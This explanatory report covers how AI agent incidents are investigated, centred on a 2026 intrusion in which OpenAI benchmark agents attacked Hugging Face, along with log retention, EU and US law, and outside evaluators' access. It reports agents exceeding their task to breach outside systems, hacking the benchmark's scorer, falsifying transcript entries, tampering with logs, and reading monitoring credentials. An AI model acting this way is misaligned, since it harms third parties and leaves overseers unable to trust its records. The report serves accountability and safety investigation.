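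The discovery depended on OpenAI keeping copies of the files as it removed them from public view. If the responders had just deleted them to stop the leak, they might not have known to call Hugging Face. The connection might also have come sooner. Help Net Security noted on 20 July that Hugging Face hadn't published its indicators of compromise, the technical traces that others can search for. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on 16 July and had published it, OpenAI could have recognised its own server that day.

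### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. Its staff then had analysis agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline and identify the stolen credentials. The staff first tried commercial models, which blocked some of the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The METR and Redwood team had the same trouble with safety filters a few weeks later, until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the cyber filters.

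The full reconstruction appeared on 27 July as Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* puts the total at about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily numbers:

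| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The count of actions starts two days before OpenAI's first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, so the total probably includes preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but investigators had to examine them to learn this.

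The findings also changed over time. On 16 July, Hugging Face had no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that by early August, the customer content known to have been reached was five datasets. The list OpenAI published on 26 August includes command execution on 41 production machines and the download of four private code repositories.

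Hugging Face described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent". Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' transcripts, counted about 700 agents taking part. The difference hardly matters for revoking a stolen password, but it matters for finding the cause, because much of what happened depended on agents passing discoveries to each other. Hugging Face could not easily see this exchange from its position.

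### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had more evidence after each visit. They worked under an agreement that let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later about 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million |
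| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million |

Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The team identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. It later estimated that they contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. The larger set came from a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board. The team discovered only with this larger set that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Selecting transcripts by known steps is a quick way to start, but it tends to leave out activity that investigators haven't thought to look for.

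The team received much less evidence from before 6 July, with only one transcript and no board messages. OpenAI told them that the switch to a new Artifactory had erased the old board, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old installation's storage. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old data elsewhere, but in that case the outside team didn't get to examine that data.

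### Checking how much was missing

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one. In the six cases, the action was missing because, for example, the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased that part. The report's table lists seven of these cases instead of six, so its rows add up to 101.

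Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 messages is slightly too small to support those conclusions. If 99 of the 100 messages have a known agent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 94.6% to nearly 100%. For the 93 known actions, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

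The check also measures only activity on the board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, the sample would contain none of its messages, and the search that produced the larger set of transcripts would have missed it too. The smaller set might have included such an agent, because OpenAI chose those transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion.

### Putting times on the actions

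The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The team looked for entries that happened to include a clock reading, such as the output of a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. For example, if one entry showed 14:00 and another twenty entries later showed 14:10, the team would estimate 14:02:30 for the fifth entry after the first reading.

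The team tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in the long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

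Several events appear in both reports, which allows a rough comparison.

| Event | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the main message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41; 14 credentials | 10 July, about 09:40; two credentials |
| A Hugging Face machine first discloses internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
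| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |

The last three times agree closely, but the agreement isn't fully independent because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. The seven-hour gap in the first row probably comes from different definitions. The agent that founded the board learned that it could create entries, and about seven hours later it used one to ask for help. OpenAI seems to have counted the first test entry, while the outside team seems to have counted the first message meant for someone else.

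The number of credentials is harder to explain. The agent may have found two at first and the rest later, or one of the investigations may be wrong.

### AI analysts that made mistakes

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and summarise what they found. The model use cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits and raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

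The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the team sometimes took a while to notice errors in them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

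Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst was an obvious weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The team was asking it to report on its own misconduct and on that of agents it had worked with. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. Having an unrelated model check at least a sample of the findings would have been useful. Hugging Face used an unrelated model for its reconstruction, but without OpenAI's transcripts.

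For this reason, some of the report's findings deserve more trust than others. People can check a quoted message against the board, and the timestamp tests compare estimates with known values. Broad judgements, such as how often agents tried to deceive humans, depend much more on what the analysts chose to pass on.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The five datasets that the agents accessed had names and files connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. This suggests that the agents wanted the answers, and OpenAI says much the same. But their motives look less simple in the transcripts, which include their raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

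| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. The team didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because earlier attempts could reveal how the scorer worked.

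The agents' reasoning also revealed an apparently mistaken belief about scoring that no log of actions could have shown. The agents had worked out how to calculate the secret value they were supposed to capture, but they didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of that effort.

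The tasks were another cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also reviewed the main model's training and found that it had been rewarded for getting around restrictions in earlier tasks. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the unsolved tasks are a contextual factor, the training rewards are a system factor, and the false belief about the scorer is a cognitive error.

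OpenAI has since run a test that resembles counterfactual replay. It reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's public products. The outside team couldn't run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited outsiders to studying old transcripts. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so a supervised replay would still be possible.

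### Transcripts with false entries

About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript doesn't match what the machine did. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the board.

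Judging by the agents' own reasoning, their falsifications were meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but investigators read the same transcripts. Wijk and colleagues looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none, though they acknowledge that a sufficiently skilful one might leave no trace. They also saw many attempts to change existing transcript entries, but none that succeeded by 13 July.

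OpenAI seemed to contradict this in a report published the same day, which said that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". There are at least three ways to reconcile the two statements.

OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents couldn't influence, and its graders and monitors may use it. If such a log exists, OpenAI could compare the 96 transcripts with it to establish what actually happened in each case. Neither report mentions such a comparison.

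OpenAI may instead mean that no agent altered an entry after the system stored it. Both statements would then be correct, because the false entries would not have changed since they were written. This reading fits the evidence best, since neither investigation found a successful later change, but it fits OpenAI's wording less well. The sentence is about attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, which would seem to include false results.

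The statement may also be true for the less reassuring reason that no grader or monitor read the false entries, so none could be misled by them. OpenAI apparently had no grader that read the transcripts in this test, and its monitoring of reasoning text had focused on internal coding agents.

OpenAI could settle the question by saying which log it means. Until then, an investigator should treat a tool result in these transcripts as unconfirmed unless another record supports it. Other records do support the main events. Hugging Face's evidence also shows the break-in, and the copy of the board contains the agents' messages.

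OpenAI made that copy on 20 July. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that Artifactory ran on and read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, partly because they had little reason to, but they can't rule it out.

### Incidents that came to light months later

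OpenAI reviewed older records and found that the behaviour had started well before the first alert. An agent wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, and the first message on a board dates from 12 May. On 26 May, agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. An internal team had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access at about that time, but the investigation that established this sequence of events began only after 19 July.

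Anthropic also found old incidents by searching past evaluation runs. In July it disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents going back to April. A search like this works only if the company has kept the transcripts, and what the company finds depends on how many runs it searches and what it looks for.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal belonging to the Medicare health scheme. The agency heard about it 84 days later. OpenAI learned of the access in August, so between 10 and 40 of those days passed after OpenAI knew. Better telemetry or a faster search could have shortened the time before OpenAI found out, but the rest of the delay depended on how quickly it told the agency.

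## Who may see the records, and how long must they be kept?

An organisation that learns of an intrusion after 84 days, as the Australian agency did, can investigate it properly only if its logs go back that far. It will probably also need other parties' records. Even in the small invoice case, five parties hold evidence, and each has reasons to withhold some of it.

| Party | What it holds | What it may withhold |
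|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompt as the model received it, the exact model version, the readable reasoning | Weights, its own system message and raw reasoning, as trade secrets |
| Agent developer | The harness code, its change log and its default settings | Source code and faults it hasn't fixed yet |
| Invoice company | Traces, permissions, approvals and the clerk's instruction | Nearly everything, until a court or regulator asks |
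| Tool operators, such as the bank | Their own logs of orders and changes | Other customers' data, including the name on the thief's account |
| Supplier | Its real bank details, and the fact that the money never came | Its correspondence and its own security problems |

Some of this evidence can be read only if two parties cooperate. Bolin explains that when a Codex customer has a zero-retention agreement, the customer holds the encrypted reasoning and OpenAI keeps only the key needed to decrypt it.

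The supplier is in the weakest position. A sole trader in the EU has a legal right to see the personal data that the invoice company holds about them, which could include the altered bank details. A limited company has no such right, so it would have to persuade the invoice company to share the records or sue it.

Parties also choose how much to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents and includes no code and none of the agents' real messages. Hugging Face's report is shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. Victims may also ask for details to be withheld. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to break into US government websites but left out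 the agencies' names at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### What disappears first

In the Help Net Security interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue discusses incidents in which employees used AI services without permission. She says the first records lost are usually the firewall's logs of connections to AI services, which are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. Data held only in a computer's memory is even easier to lose, because any further use of the machine may overwrite it. Some companies take three days to discover that they can't find a log or never kept it.

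Model providers delete data on a schedule. In 2025, OpenAI kept the content of API calls for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and Google kept Gemini API content for 55 days. Anthropic deleted most API content within 30 days but could keep material flagged as a breach of its usage policy for up to two years. These terms change, so an investigator should look up the ones in force on the day of the run. If the supplier complains three weeks after the payment, a 30-day limit leaves nine days to ask the provider for its copy.

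Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider generally doesn't store prompts and outputs after returning the answer. This protects the customer's data from a breach at the provider, but the customer's own trace may then be the only copy, and a court can't recover data that nobody stored. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero retention.

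The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long records need to be kept. OpenAI's investigation began after 19 July and traced the agents' use of Artifactory back to 20 April, 90 days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review of stored transcripts that began after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have had no transcripts from before late June, but its incidents went back to April. Six months would have been enough in both cases and for the Australian portal. This comparison is biased in favour of six months, though, because investigators can't find incidents whose records have already been deleted.

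### Why the company can't keep everything

The invoice company's trace contains the name and phone number in the email, the clerk's instructions and possibly a supplier's private bank details. Tool results can also contain passwords and access tokens, so an archive of full contexts is an attractive target for thieves.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a close equivalent in the UK, allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose for using the data requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the company has to choose one and justify it. People can ask the company to erase their data, but it may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

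The company can easily justify refusing to erase the email once it knows about the fraud, because the email is evidence. Before then, the email looks like a routine message, and the company has a weaker case for keeping it. The thief could even pose as the supplier and ask the company to erase it.

Several methods keep some of the evidence without leaving everything readable. The table uses invented values to show what each would do to event 4.

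| Method | What the log shows | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Account 4417 replaced by 9023 | Nothing |
| Redaction with a fixed label | Account [removed] replaced by [removed] | The evidence that the account changed |
| Redaction with consistent pseudonyms | Account A-71c replaced by A-e05 | The real numbers, unless someone with the key helps |
| Encryption | An unreadable block and its digest | Time, while somebody authorises access |
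| Encryption, with the key later deleted | The same block | The content, permanently |

Redaction at source removes sensitive text before the harness stores it, so nobody can steal it from the log. But if a program replaced every account number with the same label, the investigator could not tell that the account that was paid also appears in the attachment, which is the most important fact in the case. Consistent pseudonyms give each number its own label and use it every time, so the investigator can see that A-e05 appears in both places and can search for other payments to it.

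An ordinary digest makes a poor pseudonym. A ten-digit account number has 10 billion possible values, and a graphics card that tries a billion a second gets through them all in ten seconds. The harness should use a keyed digest instead:

$$p = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{account number})$$

Only someone with the key $k$ can test guesses, so the company should store the key away from the log.

Even good pseudonyms cover only the data that the redaction program detects. The program may miss a password in an unusual format, or it may remove too much and delete the injected paragraph along with the personal details around it, and nobody can undo either mistake later.

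Encryption keeps that option open. The harness encrypts each segment $m_i$ with its own key $k_i$ and stores the result, $c_i$, while the hash chain includes only the digest of $c_i$:

$$c_i = E_{k_i}(m_i), \qquad d_i = H(c_i)$$

To erase the email, the company deletes $k_i$. The encrypted block and its digest stay in place, so the chain remains valid, but nobody can read the email. Storing a separate key for each segment takes little space. The 200-step run in the earlier storage example has about 420 segments, so its keys need about 13 KB at 32 bytes each.

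After deletion, an investigator can still use a digest of the email's readable text to check a copy from the mail provider. But that digest may itself count as personal data, because it can identify a person's message. A digest of the encrypted block avoids most of that problem, but the investigator can't use it to check the provider's copy.

Deleting a key also doesn't remove the information from other places. A compacted summary of the email and a memory entry the agent wrote from it have different keys, and backups may contain copies of the deleted key. To honour an erasure request fully, the company has to follow the same forward links an investigator would.

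An employee could also delete a key to hide something, and the hash chain would still verify. The company should therefore log each deletion with the request that prompted it, require a second person to approve it, and block deletions for any run under investigation.

Tiered access limits who can read the content while the records are kept. Engineers can usually work with times, tool names and error rates, while only a few investigators need the text of an email. But waiting for approval to read the content delays an investigation. The AI Security Institute's staff were reading transcripts within minutes of their alert, which would have been impossible if approval took a day. A sensible compromise is to let the person on call open the records immediately but log the access and have someone review it afterwards.

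### The EU's logging and reporting duties

The EU AI Act has four provisions that directly concern records and incidents. All four apply to high-risk AI systems.

| Provision | Who has to do what | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system's design must allow automatic logging of events throughout its lifetime | None |
| Article 19 | The provider keeps the automatic logs that are under its control | At least six months |
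| Article 26(6) | The organisation that uses the system keeps the automatic logs that are under its control | At least six months |
| Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the national authority | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Six months is the minimum, and the right period depends on the system's purpose. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and both articles specifically mention data protection law. The words "under its control" matter for agents because the provider and the user may each have only part of the log.

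Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, monitor the system in use and track it after its sale. It doesn't mention prompts, context or tool results. It lists specific contents, such as the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore keep a log for six months and still have no record of the text that misled its agent.

Article 73 covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the 15-day limit runs from when it becomes aware of the incident. Its first report can be incomplete. Until it has informed the authorities,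 it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which would rule out wiping the agent's machine or replacing its model.

None of this is in force yet for most systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The new dates, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives them, are:

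- 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 73 is in a different chapter from the other three, but it has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. A grace period also exempts many systems on the market before these dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

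An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the invoice agent probably wouldn't be, because paying suppliers isn't among the listed uses. Tax law might require the company to keep its invoices for years, but the AI Act wouldn't require it to keep the agent's trace.

A technical standard could eventually make Article 12 more specific. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have been preparing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that was at the Draft International Standard stage in 2025. Following the finished standard would be voluntary, and would create a legal presumption of compliance with Article 12 only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard and published its reference.

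### Do the duties cover internal tests?

The most serious known agent incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, which most of these rules don't cover. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that term means a planned trial outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a simulated network.

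Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, whether or not the use is high-risk. The duty applies only to models on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover an unreleased research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

California's law on frontier models, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls,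 if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies, but the condition about increased risk would still have to be met.

As of KQED's report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. KQED notes that the others may have had failures they didn't disclose.

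The US government became more demanding in October, after Anthropic disclosed more incidents from its evaluations. The Trump administration told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix the problems, according to *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* in The Insider, a Russian-language outlet. The demand applies to internal tests, because the incidents came from them. It is less clear whether the demand is legally binding, because The Insider says in one place that the administration urged the companies to act and in another that it obliged them to.

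Illinois has an audit requirement that starts in 2028. It will help more with internal tests if auditors can read the test transcripts and not only the policies. A scheduled audit also differs from an incident investigation, since an agent can break out soon after the audit ends. The guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its US and UK partners advises organisations that adopt agents, but doesn't require anyone to report or keep anything.

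Data protection law can apply even if AI law doesn't. Under the GDPR, an organisation that controls personal data generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator of a breach, whether the intruder was a person, an AI product or a model under test. If an agent escaped and breached another organisation's data, this duty would fall on that organisation and not necessarily on the agent's developer.

### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

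No authority is entitled to investigate, so outsiders depend on what the developer agrees to. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the benchmark question and set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

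The agreement left out several questions that someone who wanted to prevent a repetition would ask:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced it and how to correct it
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's and other systems
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The team could ask for datasets but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It spoke with nine researchers in some depth. It took no payment from OpenAI but used free computing credits, and it didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication.

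OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the draft, and the team changed some structure, emphasis and tone in response. As a safeguard, the published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text points out.

Redaction can weaken a finding without changing it. For example, the team estimated that container resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time from the transcripts. It believes this figure overstates how much activity was lost, but its reasons are redacted, so readers have to trust the team's reasoning and OpenAI's reason for the redaction.

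Critics say these conditions are incompatible with independence. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Wijk and colleagues argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control over the report. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had refused any request for data and why it had provided such a limited period. He pointed to nearly 20,000 messages that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks.

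The report contains embarrassing findings, including the falsified transcripts, so OpenAI evidently didn't use its right to remove everything unfavourable. The German website supports the critics' complaint about the investigation's scope. OpenAI couldn't redact messages on someone else's server, and investigators limited to seven questions and 18 days had no reason to look for them.

### Access after the Hugging Face investigation

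METR wants more than it got in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it considers necessary for a thorough investigation:

1. Run every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations.
2. Read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident.
3. Interview staff.
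4. Run classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For deeper work, METR also suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour changes. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months and proposes a quicker, narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

Two later agreements partly address this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI with the August investigation.

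| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Access | Selected transcripts and messages; no access to the main model | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints and training data |
| Limits | Seven questions and fixed dates | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight |
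| Redactions | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined; METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has the highest of three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which reviews the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments of risks, safety practices and incidents.

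Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no log that shows it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it makes the surviving records much more important.

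The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI provides what each assessment needs instead of general access, and it presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord. An assessor with a fixed list of materials can answer the questions it came with, but is less likely to come across a message board that nobody told it about.

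### What developers want to keep secret

Anthropic gives two reasons for confidentiality. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are reasonable, since a published account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent escape the same way, and a competitor could learn from a training log.

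But the same information may be needed to judge the risk. NDTV cites a person familiar with the negotiations who calls this a key source of disputes and redactions. Training data, for example, is valuable to a competitor and is also the best place to look for the origin of an agent's bad behaviour.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what can be lost between a private report and its public version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was true, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. Pointing this out required an outsider who had read both versions.

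The companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator that criticises a developer too harshly may worry that it won't be invited back, even if it is unpaid. The right to question redactions in public helps with this, but only if the evaluator has been given access.

### An agency that doesn't need permission

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body that could investigate without the developer's consent. They made the argument in *The Guardian*, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The board can demand evidence, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

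Existing authorities don't fill this role. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but criminal investigators try to establish who broke which law, and their findings may not include how a training run rewarded the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena say no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. Senator Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits.

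Arnold and Llerena include several protections for developers. An investigation would start only after a defined trigger and cover only that incident, certain confidential information would have legal protection, and one agency would have priority so a company doesn't face several agencies at once. These protections partly address the trade secret objection, since investigators could read the training data without publishing it. They wouldn't satisfy a developer that fears leaks from the agency.

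The trigger would be hard to define. Limiting it to death or catastrophic harm, as most of California's definition does, would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face. Including any unauthorised action by an agent would overwhelm the agency, since METR had already documented 44 deliberate violations of users' intentions by May 2026, according to The Decoder. Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems might be a workable threshold, because the victim can often report it even if the developer doesn't.

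The duty to preserve evidence would have to start before the investigation, because a provider may automatically delete its copy of a prompt after 30 days. The duty would need to cover the agent's transcripts, the message stores and the exact model weights, and the company would need to suspend routine deletion as soon as anyone there suspected an incident.
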